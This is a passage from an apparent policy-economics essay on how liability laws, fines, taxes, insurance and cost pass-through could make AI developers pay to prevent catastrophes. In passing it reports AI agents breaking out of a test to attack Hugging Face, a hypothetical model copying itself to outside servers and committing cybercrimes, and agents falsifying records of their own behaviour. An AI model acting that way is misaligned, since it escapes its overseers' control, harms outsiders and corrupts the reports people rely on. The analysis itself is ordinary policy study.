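| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework and following it, reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, protecting whistleblowers |
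| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publishing a safety framework, registering with the state, reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Fines for developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Testing the most capable models, reducing the serious risks they pose, reporting serious incidents, protecting the models from theft |

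New York also charges large developers for the office that oversees them, much as a dam owner might pay for the inspector's visits.

SB 53 mostly makes developers pay for disclosure. It requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so one that promises little can comply cheaply. Publication still has some value, because employees and prosecutors can compare the promises with what the company does. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care might also look at its framework and those of its competitors.

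The EU comes closer to making developers bear the cost of prevention itself, because it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can examine a model and restrict its sale. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear whether the Act covers an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test. Illinois's audits could help here if the auditors examine testing as well as released products.

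### Fines and the cost of obeying

The main duties in the state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. For the largest developers, the percentage is far smaller. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 16 minutes.

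The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its first-half rate for a year, its maximum fine would be about $980 million.

Suppose a developer could save $100 million by skipping a safeguard that the law requires. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the regulator were certain to find out, but a $980 million fine would if the chance of paying it were above about 10 percent. States can fine a company for several violations, but they would need at least 100 violations at $1 million each to match the savings. American fines therefore seem too small to make a large developer buy an expensive safeguard, though a company may obey anyway to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit.

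Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what the state laws cost developers. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that bringing an AI system worth €170,000 into line with its rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. That estimate was for products such as hiring software, so it is a poor guide to frontier models. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, but only about 0.06 percent for Anthropic. For a company of Anthropic's size, a rule that delays a model could easily cost more than the audits and reports.

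### Taxes and levies

A government that does not know which safeguards to require could tax the risk instead. The imaginary company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the company had to pay a tax equal to that loss, it would spend $100 million on safeguards that removed 60 percent of the risk, because they would cut its tax by $600 million. It would not spend another $400 million on a delay that removed a further 30 percent, because that would cut its tax by only $300 million. Someone who thinks a wrongdoer owes more than the harm is worth could favor a tax a third higher, at which the company would break even on the delay.

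The tax depends on an estimate of the risk. If experts put the chance of disaster between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the tax could be between $100 million and $10 billion. A levy on revenue or computing power would be much easier to collect, but a developer could not reduce it by being more careful.

A levy could still pay for prevention that no single developer has enough reason to fund. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, points out that safety research is a public good, since one company can use another's discovery without leaving less for others. Even a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would ignore how its research benefits competitors. Weil suggests prizes and other public subsidies. If taxpayers fund them, people who did nothing wrong pay, whereas a levy would charge the industry that creates the risk. For years, American oil companies paid a tax on each barrel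 into a fund for cleaning up spills. Ferzan would object to such a levy on AI as a form of liability, because careful developers would pay at the same rate as careless ones. A government could answer that the levy was simply a tax, and that governments routinely tax people who have done nothing wrong.

### State rules and a national law

Developers would prefer one national rule to many state rules, but a national law could cost them either more or less. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must still obey state AI laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

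Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill in October 2026, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*. Mowshowitz worried that the leaked draft would displace too much state law. A federal law that cancelled Illinois's audits and required nothing similar would move part of the cost of prevention back to the public.

Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed more demanding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he would also block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This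 could be his most expensive proposal for developers, since it could stop them from selling a finished product.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He has good reason to distrust rules written by the company he describes as winning the race. But if Congress adopted Amodei's principles and an independent agency set the thresholds, it would matter much less who had proposed the principles.

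Weil adds that strict rules in one country may push AI development into others. A developer abroad might have no assets that a court could seize, so he suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments. He also thinks liability would do little to restrain governments that took over AI companies, since officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones.

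### Why damages do not deter a company that cannot pay

Any company, however large and well run, is judgment-proof if a disaster costs more than it can pay.

Suppose the imaginary company is worth $50 billion. If its model kills a million people, the harm is $10 trillion, but victims can collect only $50 billion. At a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the expected loss is $5 million for the company and $1 billion for the public. The $100 million of safeguards would remove 60 percent of the risk, which is worth $600 million to the public but only $3 million to the company's owners, so owners who care only about money will not buy them.

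Insurance could change this if the law required it and insurers charged less to safer companies. The table gives the total that victims could collect from the company and its insurer together, assuming that the premium matches the risk exactly:

| Total that victims could collect | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards | Saving from the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
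| $500 billion | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| $2 trillion | $200 million | $80 million | $120 million |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |

Buying the safeguards would save the company money only if victims could collect more than about $1.67 trillion. A $500 billion insurance requirement would be extraordinarily large, but it would still be too small to give the company that incentive.

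*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) discusses how the prospect of bankruptcy makes some precautions cheaper for a company's owners, because money spent on safeguards is money that victims cannot collect later. If a company had an even chance of going bankrupt from an accident, each dollar of safeguards would effectively cost its owners about 50 cents. But at a 1 in 10,000 chance, the discount would be a hundredth of a cent per dollar, so it makes almost no difference to the risk of a catastrophe.

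There is good evidence from other industries that judgment-proofness matters. Trout cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower of an insurance requirement for Texas oil and gas producers. It found that small producers caused less environmental damage once they could no longer escape as much of the cost through bankruptcy. They also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. An important difference is that insurers have no experience of AI catastrophes, while they had seen many leaking wells.

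### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make a company more careless, because the insurer will pay for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers make people safer only if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

Insurers have several ways to prevent losses. They can make an insured company pay the first part of every claim, charge it more if it takes bigger risks, inspect it, or refuse to cover it until it adopts a safety standard. They sometimes fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers jointly paid for an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. A few large insurers could organize such an effort much more easily than millions of drivers.

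But insurers have also charged too little to win customers, and some have encouraged companies to hide information or adopt safety measures only for show. Trout first asks what would make a company too careless without insurance, and then whether its insurer could do anything about it. The answer to the second question depends on the kind of company, risk, insurer and insurance market.

He thinks insurers have the least to add when the likely victims are a company's own customers. Customers may stop buying a product that hurts them, so the company already has a reason to be careful. Outsiders can't punish the company this way, so insurers could help most with large accidents that hurt outsiders, where company leaders are also most likely to be overconfident. One of his examples, published seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, is an AI model that copies itself to outside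 servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

Insurers have a financial reason to reduce a developer's risks only where the law makes the developer liable for them. Trout also writes that "Insurers will never replace the police," because policies cover accidents but not deliberate attacks.

The insurer also has to be able to tell whether a company is careful. In the table's last row, the safeguards lower the company's premium by $600 million if the insurer can verify the full reduction in risk. If it can verify only a tenth of the reduction, it will lower the premium by $60 million, and the company will be better off skipping the safeguards. The insurer would have to verify at least a sixth for the company not to lose money on them. That might be hard, because AI agents have falsified records of their own behavior and METR is not confident that Anthropic's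 methods would detect a higher risk.

Trout doubts that developers will buy the right insurance voluntarily, since a judgment-proof company gains little by insuring against losses it would never pay. He proposes a legal insurance requirement that focuses on catastrophes and encourages a single specialized insurer to cover the few major developers. He would prefer that insurer to be a mutual, owned by its customers. He would ban pure captives, insurers that belong to the company they insure, because they would mostly move that company's own money around.

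A mutual would give each developer a reason to watch the others, because all of them would pay for an accident at any one. But it would not raise much new money. If five developers were worth $50 billion each, their mutual could collect at most $250 billion, far below the $1.67 trillion needed in the example. The developers might also agree to be lenient with one another. Trout has some interest in the idea succeeding because he works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund his research. I think his argument is strongest as a case for better monitoring, which could be valuable even if the mutual could never pay for the worst disaster.

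### Anthropic's warning about insurance

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its first public filing, on October 26, 2026, the company said that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI accident. Platkin LLP cites page 53 of the amended filing of November 10 for the same warning about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". Anthropic also warned that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", in a passage quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

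The warning is plausible. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have very roughly $700 billion of capital to cover all their risks, including hurricanes and earthquakes. A $10 trillion disaster would cost about fourteen times that.

Insurance has also fallen short on much smaller losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers may be becoming less willing to cover AI at all. Allen wants insurance to speed up the use of AI, whereas Trout wants insurers to make developers more careful. A policy that pays quickly for ordinary mistakes could serve Allen's aim while doing nothing about catastrophes.

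Anthropic's SEC filing was unusually thorough about risk. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) counted about 90 pages of risks in a document of roughly 300. But companies list remote dangers partly so that shareholders cannot later accuse them of hiding anything, so the filing is better evidence about who would pay for a disaster than about how likely one is. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares, about half a percent of the $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic may have cost the United States. If neither the company nor its insurers can pay for a catastrophe, most of the loss will fall on the victims and taxpayers.

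### Compulsory cover and help from the state

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for requiring companies to insure against a disaster they could not pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor has to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all these reactors share the extra cost, up to a limit per reactor. The two layers together provide more than $16 billion. Operators are not liable above that total, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

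A similar scheme for AI would guarantee that victims of a medium-sized accident got paid, even if the developer responsible had gone bankrupt. But $16 billion would cover very little of the damage from a catastrophe, and a legal cap on what developers owe would protect them from the cost of the largest risks. California's and New York's laws do not require developers to carry this kind of insurance.

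The government could cover the rest as insurer of last resort. Whether this improves safety depends on whether the government charges for the cover. Suppose the imaginary company and its insurers cover the first $500 billion of a $10 trillion loss, and the government covers the other $9.5 trillion. The fair price of the government's share is $950 million. If the government charges this price and lowers it for safer companies, the $100 million of safeguards save the company $600 million in total. If the government provides the cover for free, the safeguards save the company only $30 million, and taxpayers bear most of the risk.

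Governments have often provided this kind of cover cheaply. When many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from a large attack. The government charges no premium, though it can recover some of the money from policyholders afterwards. Such support is easier to defend for terrorism than for AI, because a building's owner does not create the terrorist threat.

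A government may also end up as insurer of last resort without deciding to. If developers expect a bailout, they have less reason to be careful, a problem that Trout calls charity hazard. A government could reduce charity hazard by charging developers in advance, or by announcing that it would compensate victims but let the company and its shareholders lose everything. Developers might not believe this announcement if hospitals and banks depended on the company's models. A premium for the risk of human extinction could work only as a deterrent, like Soares's apocalypse insurance.

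### Customers and staff

Anthropic was founded partly on the idea that market pressure can improve safety, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. He claims that once a few people have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

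This could make companies pay for prevention, since a developer that lost good researchers over safety would have to spend more on either safety or salaries. But Amodei doesn't say how many recruits turned companies down over safety or what those companies changed, and he obviously benefits if people believe the story. A researcher could test it by asking people why they turned down job offers, then checking whether the companies they rejected over safety changed their practices more than others did.

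Employees can also put pressure on a company from inside. OpenAI canceled the release of a model because its own researchers had safety concerns. We cannot infer from one case how often staff succeed, and a company could replace people who keep objecting.

Customers have weaker reasons to protect the public. A bank that buys an AI system wants its own data kept safe, and may pay more for a developer with a good record. It has much less reason to pay to protect a hospital on another continent from that developer's experimental agents. Trout finds the same difference between accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt strangers. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, or promises to cover somebody else's losses without a limit. Companies often make such promises to customers. These promises would give a developer a reason to be careful with its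 customers, but would not help a stranger without a contract.

Competition can also discourage caution. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and Karpf thinks the present race for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that delaying or restricting a model for safety could hurt the company's competitive position and customer relationships, which gives some reason to doubt that the market reliably rewards caution.

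### Investors

Investors lose money when a company pays a fine or loses a lawsuit, so they may push it to avoid both. But an investor who bought $10,000 of shares can lose only $10,000, whether a disaster costs $100 billion or $10 trillion. Like a judgment-proof company, shareholders therefore have a reason to prevent accidents that would damage their company, but no extra financial reason to prevent the much larger losses that would fall on other people.

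Investors who want Anthropic to take fewer risks may also lack the votes to make it do so. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. This should protect the company from investors who want it to take more risks, but it also weakens the influence of those who want more caution.

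Selling the shares probably has little effect either. Economists who studied the campaign to get investors to sell their shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa found hardly any effect on share prices, because other investors were willing to buy. The campaign may still have embarrassed companies or influenced governments, effects that share prices would not fully reflect.

Directors and executives may feel the pressure more personally. According to Sellers, Anthropic disclosed that the insurance protecting its directors and executives from lawsuits was getting more expensive. If the insurer charged less after an outside audit, they would have a reason to arrange one. Raising premiums for every AI company, however careful, would increase costs without creating that incentive.

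### Public campaigns

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center criticized the company for racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and for abandoning a commitment to pause on its own if necessary. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

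Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after the largest initial public offering on record. The statement did not stop investors from buying, but most had probably decided before it appeared. It might have lowered the price slightly, though nobody seems to have measured this.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Ortutay reports that Amodei denied the delay was a response to any specific security incident or concern, and that he wanted the company to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety."

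Anthropic has not published the cost of the delay, but it could be large. At its first-half rate, the company takes in about $3.8 billion in six weeks. If the delay reduced sales by 5 percent, an invented figure used only for a rough calculation, the cost would be about $190 million, far more than New York's maximum fine for a first violation. The true cost would depend mostly on whether competitors released better models in the meantime.

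The campaign could have influenced the length of the delay, or had no effect on it. In the previous three months, Anthropic had also faced a critical review from METR, a lawsuit from four nonprofits, and publicity over its models' break-ins. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, two months before the statement.

The effect of such campaigns will be hard to measure because there are few frontier developers and the same news reaches all of them. Researchers could compare what the developers do before and after a campaign that names only one of them. Now that the public can trade Anthropic's shares, researchers could also check whether the price falls when a new statement appears. That would show how much investors expect a campaign to cost the company, but not whether any of that money would go to safety. Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, but would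 need a regulator's permission to ignore a legal limit.

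## Who ends up paying

If a court makes an AI developer spend $100 million on safeguards, the money ultimately comes from people. Shareholders may earn less, customers may pay higher prices, staff may get smaller raises, and suppliers may sell less. If the safeguards also delay the developer's next model, people waiting for it lose the benefit of having it sooner. Many of these people are not liable for the risk, so it matters how much each group loses.

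A cost tends to fall on whoever is least able to avoid it. If only one company has to pay more, its customers can switch to a rival, so it can't raise its prices much and its shareholders bear most of the cost. If every company has to pay more, customers have no cheaper rival to switch to, so companies can pass more of the cost on to them. Who pays also depends on the form of the charge. A company that owes a fixed sum for something it has already done will owe the same whatever prices it sets, so it has no new reason to raise them. A charge on each sale makes selling at the old price less profitable, so prices usually rise.

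### The price of cigarettes

In the 1990s, American states sued cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The companies settled in 1998 for about $250 billion over 25 years. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) explains that the settlement tied most of the payments to future cigarette sales, instead of charging each company for its past conduct as an ordinary settlement would. The settlement therefore worked like a tax of about 40 cents a pack.

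*The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (Gruber, Hartman and colleagues, 2002) reports that tobacco companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after settling, about 110 percent of the settlement charge. Other costs may explain part of the increase, but smokers seem to have paid the whole charge and perhaps a little more. In Newswise's *Tobacco's Big Four Still Smokin' Despite Huge Penalty*, the economist Ford argues that the companies could do this because addicted smokers keep buying when prices go up.

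Tobacco shareholders did better than one might expect from the largest civil settlement in American history. Their shares rose on news that the states' cases were likely to settle, apparently because investors thought a deal would end the legal threat. They were wrong, because juries then began to award huge damages to individual smokers.

Some anti-smoking campaigners had wanted a lump sum, which would have hurt the companies more. But Viscusi and Hersch point out that a charge on future sales could raise more money in total, because the companies' wealth was limited. Such a charge is one way around the problem of a judgment-proof company, but it works by passing the cost on to customers. The charge also applied to companies that entered the market after 1998, which could not have taken part in the deception that the states alleged.

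Smokers are poorer than average, so the cost of the tobacco settlements fell mostly on poorer people, but smokers also received most of the health benefits. *The impact of the Master Settlement Agreement on cigarette consumption* (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004) estimated that by 2002 the settlements had cut smoking by 13 percent among people aged 18 to 20 and over 65, and by 5 percent among those in between, mainly through higher prices. Gruber and colleagues valued the longer lives in Massachusetts alone at about $65 billion by 2025, roughly 15 times what the state would receive.

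AI differs from tobacco because higher prices might not reduce the risk. A smoker who buys fewer cigarettes is safer, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, and they could have done so even if ChatGPT had cost twice as much. A charge on AI sales would therefore have to pay for prevention or give developers a reason to be careful. States' use of the tobacco money is not an encouraging precedent for funding prevention. Viscusi and Hersch report that states put only 3.5 percent of it into tobacco control from 2000 to 2005.

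### Electricity and fuel

Since 2005, European power companies have had to hold a permit for each ton of carbon they emit. NBER's *Pass-Through of Emissions Charges in Electricity Markets* summarizes a study of Spain by Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant, who found that each extra euro of emissions costs raised wholesale electricity prices by more than 80 cents, and by about a euro at peak times. The companies had received permits for free, but they raised prices because using a permit meant giving up the chance to sell it. According to UC3M, a university in Madrid, this turned the policy into a windfall for the companies. Something similar could happen if a government limited how many frontier models companies could train and gave the permits to existing developers.

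The best evidence on how pass-through depends on whether rivals face the same cost comes from American oil refineries. When fracking made some American crude oil much cheaper, only some refineries had the pipelines and equipment to use it. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2017), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, used this to compare cost changes at one refiner with industry-wide ones. A refiner's prices moved by about 5 cents for each dollar change in its costs alone, but by about a dollar when every refiner's costs changed by that much. They calculate that consumers would bear 96 percent of a carbon tax on refineries that also applied to imported fuel.

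They also found that 45 percent of refiners would raise their prices by more than their own tax. These are cleaner companies whose dirtier rivals would owe more. If an AI charge depended on risk, a careful developer could also profit from its rivals' higher costs, which would reward it for being careful.

Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020) found that companies in several American manufacturing industries passed on to customers about 70 percent of changes in their energy costs.

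### What AI customers would pay

Nobody appears to have measured how much of their safety costs AI developers pass on to customers, but there is some evidence about how easily customers switch models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied businesses that buy access to AI models. Open models, which anyone may download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models that did equally well on tests, yet they had less than 30 percent of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most businesses that used several models relied on one of them for more than 90 percent of their work.

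In a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) estimated how customers on OpenRouter respond to prices. If one closed product's price rises by 10 percent, use of a typical closed competitor rises by about 1.3 percent, and use of a typical open one by less than 0.1 percent. If only one AI developer were charged, it could therefore probably pass more of the charge on to customers than a lone refiner could, since gasoline is much the same whoever makes it. But the leading model on OpenRouter usually keeps its position for only a few months, so a developer with permanently higher prices might lose customers whenever a rival released a better model.

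Some customers would pay more than others. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's data, found that businesses with critical tasks tolerate high prices, while hobbyists choose cheaper models.

Here is how some of the charges on developers would probably divide:

| Charge | Who probably bears most of it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for one developer's past accident | Its shareholders | The debt does not grow with sales |
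| A one-time safeguard ordered for one developer | Its shareholders | Rivals' costs stay the same |
| Monitoring of every query, required of all developers | Customers | Each sale costs more, and no developer is exempt |
| A delay for all developers | Shareholders and future users | Sales and benefits both come later |

Staff who own shares lose along with other shareholders. Researchers whom rivals want to hire can resist a pay cut, so staff with fewer job offers, such as office managers, might lose more. Safety researchers would gain, because safeguards create work for them. Chip makers lose orders if a developer trains fewer models, but not for long if other companies are waiting for the same chips.

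Pension savers are shareholders too, though their losses are usually small. Suppose a teacher has $200,000 in a pension fund that invests 0.5 percent of its money in the imaginary company worth $50 billion. If shareholders bear all of a $100 million charge, she loses $2. If an early investor sells his shares before anyone expects the charge, the buyer bears the loss.

### How pass-through reduces the discount

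Pass-through reduces any liability discount, because costs that reach people who are not liable count in full under wide proportionality. If those people bear a share *s* of the cost, and *w* is again the weight of a dollar lost by a liable person, then

counted cost = cost × [*s* + *w* × (1 − *s*)]

Suppose *w* is 0.25 and the charge is $100 million. If 5 percent is passed on to customers, as when a refiner is charged alone, the cost counts as about $29 million. At the 80 percent found in Spain, it counts as $85 million, and at 96 percent, $97 million. These figures assume that all shareholders and no customers are liable. Most of the discount might therefore remain in a lawsuit against one careless developer, but nearly all of it would disappear under a rule that raised the cost of every sale across the industry. The rule could still be worth having, but charging wrongdoers would be a poor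 reason for it.

The case for the discount would be stronger if customers were liable themselves. Weil observes that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while other people bear most of the risk. But customers can profit from a wrong without committing it. If the dam owner used half of what he saved on maintenance to lower the price of his water, a customer who knew nothing about the dam would not have endangered anybody. At most, she seems to owe the discount she received, since she had no right to a lower price that was possible only because other people were in danger.

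The same argument applies to AI customers. A price increase that covers the risk a product imposes on strangers takes away a subsidy its buyers were never entitled to. The buyers are still poorer, so a donor adding up costs should count their loss. But their complaint is weaker than that of a patient who loses access to a useful medical tool because a court made a mistake. A large customer that knows its supplier's agents keep escaping, and renews the contract without asking for better safeguards, is closer to being liable itself. On Ferzan's view, a student who uses a chatbot for homework and has never heard of the escapes owes nothing.

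The same reasoning supports taking back what shareholders gained from skipped safeguards, even if they didn't know the safeguards were skipped. The case is weaker against someone who has just bought shares at a price that already included those gains, because the seller has the profit.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* argues that it can be reasonable to make a company include insurance against physical harm in the price of its product. One of his conditions is that the risk be idiosyncratic and insurable, meaning roughly that accidents happen to different people at different times. A delivery robot that occasionally knocks somebody over meets this condition, but a catastrophe that kills a million people at once does not.

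### Would liability slow useful innovation?

People who would have gained from better AI also bear part of the cost. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan according to Big Think, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that American innovation has flourished where liability is limited. His examples include COVID vaccines, rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media. Software has had the most freedom, and he warns that tort liability could bring its dynamism "to a dramatic halt."

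These examples are suggestive, but governments often protect industries that already look promising, so the protection may not have caused the success. Small airplanes may be better evidence for Ball. Cessna stopped making its small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits, then started again after Congress restricted suits over old aircraft in 1994. But drug companies have kept inventing drugs while facing many lawsuits.

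Ball does not want to leave victims with nothing. He would consider limiting liability for developers that accept a central regulator or follow agreed safety practices. He also imagines AI systems negotiating a contract for each commercial use, with terms that depend on the risk and can include compensation for outsiders. A reader of the newsletter replied that injured bystanders usually have no contract with the developer. If a careless developer does not pay for their injuries, the bystanders have to, although the developer could have prevented the harm much more easily. This seems right, so limiting liability does not remove the cost of accidents. Ball concedes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. If so, lawsuits over everyday mistakes could slow AI down without making a catastrophe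 much less likely.

The usual answer to Ball is that prices should reflect risk. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that a product's price leaves out the danger to people who neither make nor buy it. Suppose using an AI agent for a task costs $8 and imposes $5 of expected harm on strangers. A customer who values the result at $10 will buy it, though the full cost is $13. At a price of $13, she would stop, but a customer who values it at $20 would keep buying. The innovation lost this way would be in uses whose full cost exceeds their value.

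This answer works only if the charge is about right. If courts charged $15 for the $5 risk, the second customer would stop too. It also leaves out benefits to people who don't pay for them, which is why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, also worries that differing state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, an objection that *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) tries to answer. The disadvantage seems most likely to come from fixed costs such as lawyers and audits, which a large developer can spread over many more customers.

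The benefits lost to a delay could be large. Caoui (2025) used people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to estimate how much users gain from chatbots beyond what they pay, and found that this gain rose by $37 to $53 a month per user between 2024 and 2025. Smarter models accounted for 61 percent of the increase for the average user, or roughly $23 to $32.

In the earlier example, a company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. Delaying the model averts 30 expected deaths, valued at $300 million. If the delay lasts six months and denies 10 million users a similar improvement, they lose between $1.4 billion and $1.9 billion, and their loss counts in full. The delay then looks like a mistake, however culpable the company is. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the delay is worth $3 billion and looks justified again. Users would also lose much less if they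 could switch to a rival's equally good model. Caoui's figures leave out scientific discoveries, which could matter far more. If a six-month delay postponed a treatment that would save 1,000 people a year, about 500 more people would die. But laboratory work and clinical trials take years, so a six-month delay to a model might postpone the treatment by much less.

### When the risk moves elsewhere

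A charge can also drive business to developers that escape it. Suppose a company's AI agents create 100 expected deaths, and a court makes it buy safeguards that reduce this to 40. To cover the cost, it raises its prices, and some customers move to a careless foreign rival whose agents would create 200 expected deaths if they did all the same work:

| Share of business that moves | Expected deaths from the company | Expected deaths from the rival | Total |
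|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 percent | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| 30 percent | 28 | 60 | 88 |
| 50 percent | 20 | 100 | 120 |

If more than 37.5 percent of the business moves to the rival, overall risk rises even though the company has paid for safeguards. The example assumes that risk grows with use. If most of the danger comes from training and testing, the rival's extra revenue matters more, because it can fund more capable models.

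Cigarette makers worried about losing business to companies outside the 1998 settlement. The settlement reduced their payments if they lost market share to those companies, and encouraged states to charge those companies at the same rate. In Viscusi and Hersch's figures, small brands grew from 1 percent of the market in 1997 to 8 percent in 2005, though part of this growth may reflect brands changing hands. Smokeshop (2012), a trade magazine, reported that the settling companies were demanding refunds for lost sales, arguing that states had failed to collect from their competitors. *Missouri Settles Tobacco Case* (Margolies and Sherry, 2016) describes how a loophole in Missouri's tobacco law led to a dispute that cost the state tens of millions of dollars.

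For AI, the usual fear is that development will move to China. Noema mentions the warning that restrictions would weaken the United States in competition with China. The evidence on customers is mildly reassuring, because many Chinese models are open and most buyers have stayed with closed models that cost about ten times as much. But Lisk's estimates cover only 27 weeks, in which prices hardly changed, so they can't show what buyers would do if American developers stopped releasing better models for a year.

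A government could reduce the problem by charging all developers that sell in its market, wherever they train their models. Foreign developers would gain no price advantage there, but customers would bear more of the cost because they could not switch to an uncharged developer. Charging a single careless developer would leave more of the cost with its owners and make it easier for customers to switch to its rivals. Even a charge on every sale would not reach a foreign company that tests a dangerous model without selling it, or publishes one for anyone to download.

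## How shifting the cost changes the comparison with aid

A donor with $1 million could give it to a charity that distributes malaria nets or to a campaign to make an AI developer safer. She might compare the cost of saving a life each way. Donors pay for most of the nets, but if the campaign works, the developer and its customers pay for nearly all of the prevention, so the result depends on whose money she counts.

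### A formula for the cost of a life

Suppose a bystander spends *b* on a campaign that has a chance *p* of succeeding. If it succeeds, a developer spends *d* on prevention, which saves *L* lives on average. As before, *s* is the share of the developer's cost that reaches people who are not liable, and *w* is the weight of a dollar lost by a liable person. Then

cost per life = (*b* + *p* × *d* × [*w* × (1 − *s*) + *s*]) ÷ (*p* × *L*)

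The numerator is the bystander's spending plus the expected cost to everyone else, after any liability discount. The denominator is the expected number of lives saved.

Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and has a 5 percent chance of making a developer spend $400 million on safeguards that would save 10,000 lives. On average, it saves 500 lives and costs the developer $20 million.

| What the donor counts | Total | Cost per life |
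|---|---|---|
| Only her own money | $1 million | $2,000 |
| Her money, plus the half of the developer's cost that reaches people who are not liable | $11 million | $22,000 |
| The same, plus a quarter of what liable people lose | $13.5 million | $27,000 |
| Everyone's money in full | $21 million | $42,000 |

If aid saves a life for $5,000, the campaign is two and a half times as cost-effective as aid when she counts only her own money, but less than an eighth as cost-effective when she counts everyone's.

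Even if shareholders' losses count for nothing, the campaign beats aid only if the developer passes less than 7.5 percent of its costs on to customers. For each life saved, the donor spends $2,000 and the developer spends $40,000. Adding 7.5 percent of the developer's spending to the donor's brings the total to $5,000, which is what aid costs. The campaign costs $4,000 a life at the 5 percent pass-through found for a refiner whose costs rise when its competitors' do not, and $34,000 at the 80 percent found for Spanish electricity.

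### Changing the odds and the stakes

A better chance of success helps less than one might expect. It spreads the donor's $1 million over more expected lives, but the developer pays $400 million whenever the campaign succeeds, so its cost per life stays at $40,000. Saving more lives lowers both costs:

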